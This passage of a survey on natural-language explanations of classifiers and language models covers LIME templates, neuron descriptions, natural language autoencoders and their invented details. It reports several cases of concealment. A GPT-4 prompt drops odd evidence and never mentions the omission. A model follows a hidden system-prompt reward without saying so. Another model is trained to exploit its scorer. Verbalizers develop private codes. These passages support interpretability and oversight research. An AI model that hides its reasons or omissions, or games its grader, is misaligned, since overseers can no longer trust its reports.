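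The arithmetic is correct, but the sentences are easy to misread. A reader could mistake 81% for the network's probability of refusal, which isn't in the table or the text. "40% of the whole decision" also depends on the choice of denominator. The same weight is 49% of the total weight towards refusal, and 64% of the net total after subtracting the positive weights. LIME provides no basis for choosing among these figures, and the text includes only the first.

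The templates introduced a small error. LIME's table lists the applicant's assets as "none known", but the text gives the value as "none", which presents missing information as a fact about the applicant. The text also gives a duration of "24" and a credit value of "4870" without units.

The strangest reason is "delayed payments", which the text lists near the end among minor influences in the applicant's *favour*. Few readers would expect a history of paying late to help. LIME's weights come from comparisons with invented applicants similar to this one, so perhaps the network treats most of the other credit histories as worse. The network might also have learned a chance pattern in the data, or LIME might have fitted the network badly here. Forrest and colleagues report no measure of fit for this applicant, and the text presents this reason in the same tone as the others, so a reader can't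 tell whether the network, the data or the explanation is at fault.

This is still an advantage over imitation. A generator trained on human explanations of loan refusals would almost certainly have listed delayed payments as a reason to refuse. The template reproduced the sign that LIME gave to delayed payments, so anyone who reads to the end can see the oddity. But people may not read that far. Forrest and colleagues tested the text on readers and concluded that naming all nine variables overloads them.

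### Handing the numbers to a language model

Text produced from templates reads stiffly, and someone has to write the templates. In *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei trained language models to write the text instead. They collected attribution scores for ten types of classifier on 40 datasets, using LIME and three other methods, and asked eight computer scientists to describe each chart of scores in a paragraph. Only 469 of the 700 paragraphs passed a manual check, so people with a background in the subject often failed to describe the numbers accurately.

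Burton and colleagues replaced the names of features and categories with shuffled placeholders such as F4 and C2, and put the real names back after the model had written its text. They did this so that the model could apply what it learned from one dataset to another. Although they do not discuss it, the placeholders also prevent the model from guessing a feature's effect from its name. A language model given "delayed payments" may write that late payment counted against the applicant because that is what usually follows in human text, whereas a model given "F6, 0.06" has only the number to use.

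They then checked the output of eight versions of the language model BART, sentence by sentence. Between 25% and 42% of sentences contained an error or made no sense, depending on the version. Sentences about the most influential features were fairly reliable, with error rates between 3% and 22%. Sentences about groups of features that the text did not list, such as "all the remaining features", were wrong 49% to 91% of the time. For example, one text explained why a classifier predicted that an employee would leave a company. It described three features as supporting the prediction and all the rest as counting against it, although several of the rest, including education and job level, also supported it.

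These error rates measure only how well the text matches the scores. A sentence that matches the scores can still misdescribe the classifier if the attribution method measured the influence incorrectly.

A list of separate scores can also be too simple to explain a decision. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of a fact-checking model that compares a claim with a piece of evidence. The name "Rodney" appears in both, and this match supports the claim. Scores for single words can mark each "Rodney" as important, but they can't express the match. That requires a table of scores *a*ᵢⱼ, each measuring how much word *i* and word *j* mattered together, or similar scores for pairs of longer passages.

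Sun's thesis includes two techniques that use highlighted parts of the input to produce more faithful explanation texts. *Graph-guided textual explanation generation framework*, by Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025), covers explanations of a model's predictions in general. *Explaining sources of uncertainty in automated fact-checking*, by Sun, Warren and colleagues (2026), addresses why a fact-checking model is uncertain. Explaining uncertainty is useful because the loan text, for example, cannot show whether the refusal was a close decision. If the highlights are wrong, however, either technique will steer the text towards the wrong words.

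### From ten neurons to a paragraph

Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, measured the influence of neurons inside the network instead of the influence of parts of the input. Their classifier was ResNet18, a fairly small image network, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Its accuracy was only 41.4%, which they considered acceptable because they were studying the explanations.

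Their system first runs the classifier on a picture and finds the ten neurons with the most influence on the output. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score of the predicted category and passes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Neuron *i* receives relevance from the neurons *j* in the next layer according to

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ *z*ᵢⱼ) · *R*ⱼ

where *z*ᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron *i* multiplied by the weight of its connection to neuron *j*. If neuron *j* has a relevance of 0.8 and two neurons feed into it with products of 3 and 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. In this basic form the shares become unstable when large positive and negative products nearly cancel out, because the sum in the denominator is then close to zero.

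Each of the ten neurons needs a description in words. The system takes these from MILAN, a method introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). MILAN collects the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly, marks the regions where it responded, and searches for a phrase *d* that fits this set of regions *E*. It picks the phrase with the highest value of

log *p*(*d* | *E*) − *λ* log *p*(*d*), with *λ* = 0.2

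Here *p*(*d* | *E*) is the estimated probability that a person would describe these regions with the phrase *d*, and *p*(*d*) is the estimated probability of the phrase regardless of the neuron. Two networks estimate these probabilities after training on 60,000 human descriptions of 20,000 neurons. Subtracting the second term penalises phrases that are common in general. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.20 for these regions and 0.10 in general, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.15 and 0.001. An ordinary captioning system would choose "animals". MILAN scores "animals" at −1.15 and "grass near animals" at −0.52, so it chooses the more specific phrase.

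Next, the system works out where in the picture each neuron responded. It lays a three-by-three grid over the neuron's activations and keeps the cells where the activations exceed half their maximum. Fixed rules merge cells into names such as "top" or "lower half". A reader has no way of knowing that "lower half" means the lower two rows of the grid and "upper half" the upper two. Each therefore covers two thirds of the picture, and both include the middle row.

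Finally, the language model GPT-4 turns the category, the phrases and the positions into a paragraph. For a picture of a lake, the explanation was that the classifier chose "lakeside" because it detected water in the lower half, volcanoes and mountains in the upper half, walkways near the bottom, and "items with straight features" on the left and at the bottom.

GPT-4 also selects the content, and this is the weakest part of the design. Its prompt contains instructions to drop every neuron description that doesn't fit the category, such as "animal heads" for "dentist", and never to mention the omission. The prompt's worked example is a lakeside picture whose influential neurons include one described as "Dogs and guinea pig". Relevance propagation ranked such neurons among the ten most influential, so if their descriptions are right, the explanation leaves out the non-intuitive reasons for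 the decision.

MILAN often describes neurons wrongly, so a description that doesn't fit may be a mistake rather than a strange reason the classifier uses. This is an argument for the filter, but GPT-4 is given only the phrases, so it can't tell the two cases apart. It removes whatever sounds odd, including evidence that the classifier is defective.

### Covering pictures and switching off neurons

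Wojciechowski and colleagues tested whether the texts identify what the classifier used. They compared their system with the image captioner SAT and with NLX-GPT, which answers questions about images and explains the answers. Neither of these two systems uses the classifier's measured influences.

In the covering test, people read an explanation and used white rectangles to cover the things it mentioned, up to half of the picture. If those things mattered, the classifier should change its answer. In the highlighting test, people covered everything except what the explanation mentioned. If the explanation was good, the answer should stay the same. In the masking test, people read the explanation and chose up to five neurons from a list of MILAN descriptions, and the researchers switched those neurons off.

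| Share of pictures where the answer changed | New system | NLX-GPT | SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering what the text mentions (higher is better) | 88% | 60% | 50% |
| Showing only what the text mentions (lower is better) | 66% | 84% | 80% |
| Switching off the chosen neurons (higher is better) | 66% | 19% | 20% |

The new system did best in all three tests, but its covering result is less impressive than it looks, because covering what a caption mentions also changed half of the answers. White rectangles are unlike anything in ordinary photographs and could confuse the classifier by themselves. The new system's texts are also much longer and list more places, so people may have covered more of the picture. A comparison with randomly placed rectangles of the same total area would have settled this. The highlighting result shows that the texts are incomplete, since in two thirds of the pictures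 the things they mention weren't enough to preserve the answer.

The new system shows its clearest advantage in the masking test, but the test also favours it. The system's texts are written from MILAN's phrases, and people chose neurons from a list of those phrases, so they could succeed by matching words. More importantly, the test can't show whether a neuron's description is right, because switching off a neuron only tests whether that neuron matters. If MILAN had labelled an influential neuron that responds to water "noodle dishes", and the text had repeated the phrase, readers would still have found the neuron on the list, and switching it off would still have changed the classifier's answer.

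Five experts in explainable AI and five laypeople also rated the texts from 1 to 5. The new system averaged 3.00 for overall quality, compared with 2.21 for NLX-GPT and 2.03 for SAT. Its texts were also rated the most convincing, at 3.07, though captions were easier to understand (4.32 against 3.71). The experts rated the new texts much higher than the laypeople did (3.46 against 2.54 for overall quality), although the system is meant to make classifiers accessible to non-experts.

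In a separate check, raters compared GPT-4's paragraphs with the data it had received. They found invented content in 8% of the paragraphs and missing information in 44%, and accepted 58% overall. When the open model Llama 3 70B wrote the paragraphs, invented content rose to 46% and omissions to 64%, but raters still accepted 58%. Wojciechowski and colleagues suspect that some raters were too strict about omissions, since the system is supposed to summarise. Even so, the overall acceptance rate is not much use for detecting invented content, because it was the same for both models.

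### "Items with straight features"

Of the six explanations that Wojciechowski and colleagues print, four mention straight features: those for the lakeside, a cradle, a volcano (where they are "both curved and straight") and a library. Almost any photograph contains something with a straight edge, so readers can't tell from the phrase which pictures would activate the neuron, although the neuron may still influence the decision.

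The text for a coral reef mentions "similar color patterns", a phrase that *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* lists among MILAN's failures. People described one neuron's images as "sea life", while MILAN called them "Similar color patterns". The phrase plausibly meant that the images resembled *each other*. In an explanation of a single photograph, the colours have nothing to be similar to. GPT-4 obscured the problem by adding that such patterns "are common in coral reef environments".

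GPT-4 did something similar with the volcano. One influential neuron's description was a gusher of water, and GPT-4 wrote that this "could be interpreted as lava". No measurement supports that interpretation. The neuron may respond to any bright, irregular streak, or the classifier may treat the picture as containing water. GPT-4 turned a puzzling measurement into a sensible-sounding reason. The same bias toward intuitive reasons affects systems trained on human explanations.

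MILAN's formula is meant to discourage vague phrases, but it can only choose among phrases to which its captioning network assigns a high probability. When the input is unlike the network's training examples, the specific phrase may never be a candidate. Some of MILAN's other descriptions are specific but wrong. It described a neuron that responds to brass instruments, among other things, as "noodle dishes", and one that responds to crowds as "athletes".

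### Do the descriptions fit the neurons?

The paper on MILAN compares MILAN's descriptions of neurons with human ones, on networks that MILAN had not seen in training, and calls the comparison a sanity check. On a text similarity score, MILAN reached 0.31 to 0.38, while an earlier method limited to single-word labels reached 0.21 to 0.25. People wrote their descriptions after looking at the same 15 images as MILAN, so the comparison can't show what a neuron does on other images.

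An editing experiment in the same paper is better evidence. The researchers trained a network on ten categories of photographs, half of which had the correct category name written in the corner. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test pictures with random names in the corner and 69.9% on pictures without misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Switching off 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 points, while switching off neurons chosen in the same way from the whole network raised it by less than one point. The descriptions were accurate enough for the researchers to find a real flaw and partly repair it. However, the researchers knew what flaw to look for, and the words "text" and "letter" are much clearer than "similar color patterns".

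In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) brought neuron descriptions to text networks on a large scale, using GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 XL predicts the next word of a text, which amounts to classification with the vocabulary as the categories. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, researchers using this method give a second language model passages of text with a neuron's activation for each word or word piece, and ask it for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.

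GPT-4 uses each description to predict the neuron's activations on ten passages, five with especially high activations and five picked at random. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 descriptions with scores of at least 0.8, which only 0.6% of the neurons reached. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on everything that fits the description and on nothing else.

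Even these top descriptions were inaccurate. The neuron activated for 64% of the words that fitted its description, and only 50% of the words that activated it fitted the description. The supposed neuron for days of the week responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another, described as a neuron for four-digit years, responded to 1959 but not to 2003. Among the 300, descriptions that GPT-4 scored higher were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

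Huang and colleagues show why an inaccurate description can still score highly. For example, a neuron might activate only on "2000" but be described as activating on "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of that description is wrong, but the score reflects this only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is about 0.5%. The score therefore misses descriptions that are too broad, and Bills and colleagues noticed that some of their own descriptions were too broad.

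A neuron can also respond to a concept without the network using that response. To test this, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activations of neurons thought to represent years with the values they take when the prompt says 2000. If the network uses those neurons to represent the year, the answer should become 2001. Across several such tasks, choosing neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for descriptions about numbers. Choosing neurons by how well their activations matched the concept worked much better, so the network contained neurons that affected the answer, but they could not be reliably identified from the descriptions. No single neuron was enough to change the answer in any task.

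This result differs from that of the masking test on images, where switching off five neurons often changed the classifier's answer, probably because the two studies chose their neurons differently. Wojciechowski and colleagues started with neurons that relevance propagation had already identified as influential, and used the descriptions only to help people find them again. Huang and colleagues relied on the descriptions themselves. Together, the results suggest that in these pipelines the measurement of a neuron's influence is more trustworthy than its description. The networks and tasks also differ, so I would not rely heavily on this comparison.

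The explanations can also be ambiguous. More than 30% of the descriptions by Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover pizza ingredients, all Italian food, or both. Another description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves open whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues point out that one could ask a person what they meant, but these systems don't allow that. They suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations, though it would lack the accessibility that made natural language attractive.

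### Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

Neurons often respond to more than one kind of thing, so a short phrase can leave out part of what a neuron detects. One neuron in MILAN's examples responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN's description omits the cupcakes. If that neuron is influential for a picture of cupcakes, the pipeline will report that the classifier detected dog faces, which would be false even if the measurement of influence and the wording were flawless.

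A neuron that seems to respond to one concept may respond to several. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) re-examines a GPT-2 XL neuron labelled "possibly monosemantic" (responding to one concept) in the 2023 collection. PRISM groups the inputs that activate a neuron and describes each group separately, and it found a highly diverse set of concepts for this neuron. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selects the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the highest activations for each of the two classes in a standard set of film reviews. More than 60% of the selected neurons were the same for both classes. Two independent selections of that size would share about 30% of their neurons. Some of the observed overlap may come from neurons that respond strongly to any film review.

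Recent methods try to detect neurons with more than one meaning before describing them. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) gives a measure for image networks. It represents each of a neuron's example images as a vector, sorts the vectors into two clusters, and adds up the vectors in each cluster. The measure is high when the two sums point in different directions, which suggests the neuron has at least two meanings. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) break a neuron's activations into separate meanings and revise each description against the real activations. Their descriptions match activations significantly better than descriptions written in a single pass.

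That improvement is in correlation with activations, and the audit of GPT-2 XL showed how much a correlation can miss. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that evaluations increasingly combine tests of whether a description predicts activations, whether inputs that fit it activate the neuron, and whether the neuron affects the model's output as described. Huang and colleagues had asked for roughly this combination.

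More accurate descriptions make explanation texts harder to write. If each of ten neurons has four meanings, a complete text would have to list 40, and readers of the loan text already struggled with nine variables. A system could mention only the meaning that fits the current picture, but it would have to identify that meaning from the activations. If a language model instead chooses the meaning that best suits the category, it will again filter out non-intuitive reasons.

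Some neurons may have no phrase that describes them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a concept can be a coherent, reusable unit of information inside a network and still lack a natural human description. It adds that most research focuses on concepts people readily understand, and that concepts that matter to the computation but do not match human categories remain underexplored. MILAN produces a phrase for every neuron, so some of its vaguer descriptions may belong to neurons of this kind. Activation verbalizers, which are language models trained to turn another model's activations into text, work from whole activations instead of selected neurons, but they also have to express the result in human words.

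## Explanation texts translated from internal activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. An activation verbalizer turns one such list into a few lines of text.

Training a verbalizer is difficult because nobody knows the right text for an activation. Activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoid this problem by learning from questions whose answers researchers already know. For example, researchers can instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, then give the oracle only an activation from the conversation and ask it about the topic. This restricts training to properties that researchers can establish in some other way, and the question itself gives hints about the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and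 colleagues trained their own oracles for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and found that rewording a question shifted scores by about 10% in either direction.

The main proposal, developed at Anthropic, is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which is trained without known answers. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original.

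### How the round trip works

Both parts start as copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation *h* in place of one of the prompt's tokens, and writes a text *z*. The reconstructor is cut off after the layer that *h* came from. It reads only *z* and outputs its estimate, AR(*z*). Training minimises the squared distance between the two, averaged over many activations and the texts written for them:

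loss = E ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / E ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that outputs the average for every text would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. At a score of 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what always outputting the average would give.

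Unmodified copies had never been given an activation in place of a token, and the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore began with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarised what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations at those points, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The verbalizer was first trained on another model's guesses about what a model thinks, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

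The two parts then train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, as the generator of bird descriptions did. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several texts for each activation, and training makes the texts with better reconstructions more probable. In simplified form, the verbalizer maximises

−‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖² − *β* · KL(verbalizer ‖ warm-started verbalizer)

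The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence term measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Without some constraint, the two models could converge on a code that people can't read. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

After this training, NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the texts' ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information.

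### Editing a rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the texts describe something that affects the model's output. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", which the model usually completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA text for the line break between the two lines already mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the text, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two outputs is a direction Δ:

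Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

The researchers added a multiple of Δ to the model's activation at the line break and let the model continue writing. When the multiple was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were incoherent. Even so, a change made only in words altered the output as predicted, which the imitation systems described earlier cannot do.

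Another of their experiments is closer to classification, because the model chooses between two kinds of answer and the researchers planted the reason for its choice. The user asks for an odd number, while a formula in the system prompt rewards even ones. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA texts did. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in these texts and steered the model as before, it gave more odd numbers than when they steered it in a random direction. But the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

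NLA texts can also point to a non-intuitive reason. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the texts suggested that the model treated the user as someone whose real first language was Russian. The user had mentioned vodka, but the texts referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The texts led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

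### Invented details

NLA texts contain many false statements about the input. For a passage on Korean historical records, one text included the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were correct more often than specific details, and that claims recurring in the texts for neighbouring tokens were more often true. They recommend reading the texts for themes and confirming any finding by another method.

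*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models make claims that the source passage doesn't support. A language model split each NLA text into separate claims and compared them with the passage. It found 76% to 93% of the claims unsupported or contradicted. Yet a second judge, given only the NLA text, answered multiple-choice questions about the passage's topic, tense, language and other properties with 79% to 86% accuracy. An NLA text can therefore be informative overall even when most of its details are wrong. For a passage about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, the NLA text correctly conveyed that someone's real name was at issue, but gave several invented names, including "Kristopher Ellis".

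Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The studies used different models and judges, so it is hard to say which pattern is typical. Both results are surprising because deleting a true claim from a text harms reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, which suggests that more training should reduce false claims.

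### Identifying a state without describing it

These errors concern the input, which a reader can check. An explanation is meant to show what the model is doing with the input, and claims about that are harder to check. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a successful round trip from activation to text and back gives no assurance that these claims are true. It shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but the text can still describe the activation's role wrongly.

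In one example, an explanation text describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the vector from the list of words alone. In that case, deleting the part about bad news leaves the score unchanged. Replacing that part with a false account, such as the model estimating the reader's social class, gives a text that scores about as well as the true one if the new words barely change the rebuilt vector.

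They contrast this with an intervention on Claude Haiku 3.5. Lindsey and colleagues had asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and suspected that it represented Texas as a step toward answering "Austin". To test this, they suppressed the internal feature for Texas and substituted one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had not played that role, the answer should not have changed in this way.

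Editing the text also changed the output in the rhyme experiment, which makes it look like a counterexample. Šekrst and Geld reply that the evidence came from steering the model and observing what it wrote, not from the reconstruction score. That seems right, and NLA texts remain useful as a source of hypotheses to test. Šekrst and Geld also interpret the experiment on odd and even numbers more cautiously than Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who take it as evidence of the model's underlying belief about the reward. The steering shows that the state affects the choice, but the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, since each would respond to the edit in the same way.

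Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted only claims about the input, so their deletion results don't show whether the reconstructor distinguishes true from false claims about the model's own processing. Šekrst and Geld add that the advice to confirm findings by another method is hardest to follow where people most want to use NLAs, such as when looking for a hidden goal that nobody planted and that can't be found in any record of the model's behaviour.

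### Trademark or copyright

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested part of this objection on a released NLA for the language model Qwen2.5-7B. He used its reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader. For a candidate text *c*, the reconstructor's score is

score(*c*) = cos(AR(*c*), *h*)

which is highest when the rebuilt activation points in the same direction as the real one. This stand-in has two advantages over a person: it trained together with the verbalizer, and its score uses the real activation.

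The original NLA text won all 320 comparisons with texts written for other conversations, eight for each of 40 conversations. It won only 60.2% of comparisons, across 35 conversations, with copies in which another language model had changed a single claim. Guessing would give 50%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is compatible with no ability to tell the texts apart. Changing two or four claims made little difference.

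In one conversation the user had asked about trademark compliance, and the edit changed only "trademark" to "copyright". On average, edits that made one claim false increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, and replacing the text with one from another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees. Rewording the text thus affected the reconstruction far more than making a claim false.

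The 60.2% may understate what the reconstructor can do. Denamganaï assumed that each original text was true, but Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of claims in texts from the released NLA for the same model were unsupported or contradicted. If an original claim was already false, even a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer it to another false claim. The experiment would be more convincing if the original claims were first checked against the conversation. It would still cover only claims about the input, which, as Denamganaï notes, someone could check by reading the conversation, without an NLA.

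*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), a separate audit of an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, supports this. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time and measured how far the reconstruction score fell. It fell noticeably for only about 2% of them. That figure is a lower bound, since a control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the score changed little under paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends on the gist of the text. Linear classifiers trained on the activations also recovered specific facts about three times less accurately than gist. Many of the details may not be in the activation, so a verbalizer that has learned to write in specifics would have to make them up.

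### Changing the reward, the model or the input

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. Suppose an activation points north, south, east or west with equal probability, and a text rules out north and south. This information is useful, but east and west average to zero, so any single guess of length 1 has an expected squared error of 2, the same as without the text. The ordinary NLA reward therefore gives the verbalizer no credit for ruling out north and south.

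Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added, and the reconstructor uses the text to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, a text that rules out north now helps. The verbalizer is rewarded for the total help its text gives across many noise levels. The table compares Flow-NLA with ordinary NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained themselves.

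| Language model | False or unsupported claims, ordinary NLA | False or unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Accuracy on text properties, ordinary NLA | Accuracy on text properties, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The reduction barely lowers accuracy on text properties, although most claims remain unsupported. Predictions of whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification became somewhat worse for Qwen and Apertus and better for Gemma. Lek and colleagues caution that a richer reward does not guarantee true claims.

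Dingeto changes the language model itself. His method, decodability supervision, adds small linear classifiers that read an activation during training and predict chosen facts, such as which words occurred in the recent text. The model then minimises

language-modelling loss + *w* · loss of the added classifiers

where *w* sets how much the second part counts. This pushes the model to keep those facts in a form that is easy to read. In toy models trained on template sentences, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time. On Pythia-160M, a small real language model, 44% of the context words they stated were correct, compared with 6% for a model without the added training. A fresh linear classifier read the same facts more reliably than the verbalizer did, so Dingeto recommends using such classifiers to check the text. The method covers only facts that someone chose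 in advance, and it can't be added to a finished model without further training.

In all five ordinary NLA runs on the toy models, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false wording helped to rebuild the activation. Most of that help disappeared when a separately trained reconstructor read the texts. The NLA that Denamganaï studied showed little sign of such codes, since the loss from rewriting its texts with an outside model was typically only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's text. Private codes are therefore a known risk of the training method, but there is no good evidence so far that they are common in larger NLAs.

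The most direct remedy for false claims is to reward true ones. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had a language model check each NLA text against the source passage and added its verdict to the reward. Using this extra reward throughout training made false claims rarer, largely because the texts became vague. For a passage about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The one trained with the extra reward avoided this error but was vaguer, describing an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". Applying the extra reward only for the last 50 rounds of training, after 500 ordinary ones, substantially improved accuracy and raised an automatic rating of vagueness only from 3.2 to 3.6.

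### From a state to the reason for a label

All these experiments used language models, so they don't show whether the method works on other kinds of model. It would also be harder to apply there, because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes. The wolf classifier can't generate text, so an NLA for it would need a separate language model that had somehow learned to interpret an image network's activations. The method fits better where a language model does the classifying, as with the prompted self-explanations described earlier. One could then translate only the activation just before the label, which would avoid much of the computation needed to write a text for every token.

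A basic NLA reads one layer, and the choice of layer can affect what it finds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. An NLA at a layer just before the midpoint produced texts that mentioned those flaws, while one at a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not what connected them. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once. Compared with the one-layer version, it was better at reporting a concept they had inserted at an early layer, and it did about as well or better on their other tests.

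Translating activations from more layers still yields a description of the model's state. Suppose a language model labels a film review "negative", and an accurate NLA text reports complaints about the acting, the word "sequel" and an expected answer of "negative". The activation can contain all three even if only one of them determines the label. Decodability supervision has the same limit. In Dingeto's experiments, altering the activation that held the chosen facts barely changed the model's behaviour.

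In one test, Bazzani and Mossing came close to asking for the reason behind a classification. They gave the language model Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions. In the first 30, a black square marked the correct option, and in the last it marked a wrong one. Some of the model's wrong answers came from following the square, while others were mistakes it also made without the square. A judge then read the NLA text for the last square and estimated which kind of mistake the model had made. The model sometimes relied on the square as the wolf classifier relied on snow in the background.

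Scores on this test rose during the first 100 rounds of training and then levelled off, while reconstruction kept improving. None of the changes to the NLA's inputs or rewards helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs and several other activation-based methods were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

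## Why a correct reason can make no sense to people: arguments and law

Even a perfectly faithful text explanation can baffle its readers. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, trace this to two properties of models that debates about algorithms had treated as one. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can follow them. It is non-intuitive if people can follow the rules but can't make sense of why they hold.

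They distinguish "nonintuitive" from two similar words. An "unintuitive" result is unexpected but easy to understand once someone explains it, and a "counterintuitive" result is the opposite of what people expected. A "nonintuitive" result is one that intuition can't help people understand. By these definitions, the classifier's use of the snow behind the wolves is only unintuitive. The legal scholar Paul Ohm imagines a harder case, in which marketers choose which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast.

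Inscrutability comes in degrees. A model is easier to run in one's head if it has few inputs and its output changes with each of them in a consistent direction, without jumps. Selbst and Barocas treat being able to run a model in one's head as the minimum for understanding it. But someone could apply the breakfast rule correctly every time and still have no idea why it works. Simplifying a model or summarising it in words therefore helps with inscrutability, but may only reveal a rule that is still non-intuitive.

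Insisting on causes instead of correlations wouldn't solve this either. Selbst and Barocas point out that the causes of human behaviour, such as mood, sleep and food, can be as complicated and surprising as any correlation.

### From "this is the rule" to "this rule is acceptable"

People often want an explanation so that they can judge whether a decision was justified. A description of the rule behind the decision isn't enough for that judgment. According to Selbst and Barocas, people use intuition to get from the rule to the judgment, usually without noticing.

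Their main example is a model that predicted complications from pneumonia. It had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Doctors could see at once that something was wrong and work out why. People with asthma monitor their breathing, so they went to hospital earlier, and the hospital treated them faster because it considered them high-risk. If the model had linked lower risk to skin cancer instead, even an expert could not have explained it. Such a link might be real, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it as a quirk of the data, but nothing in medical knowledge supports it.

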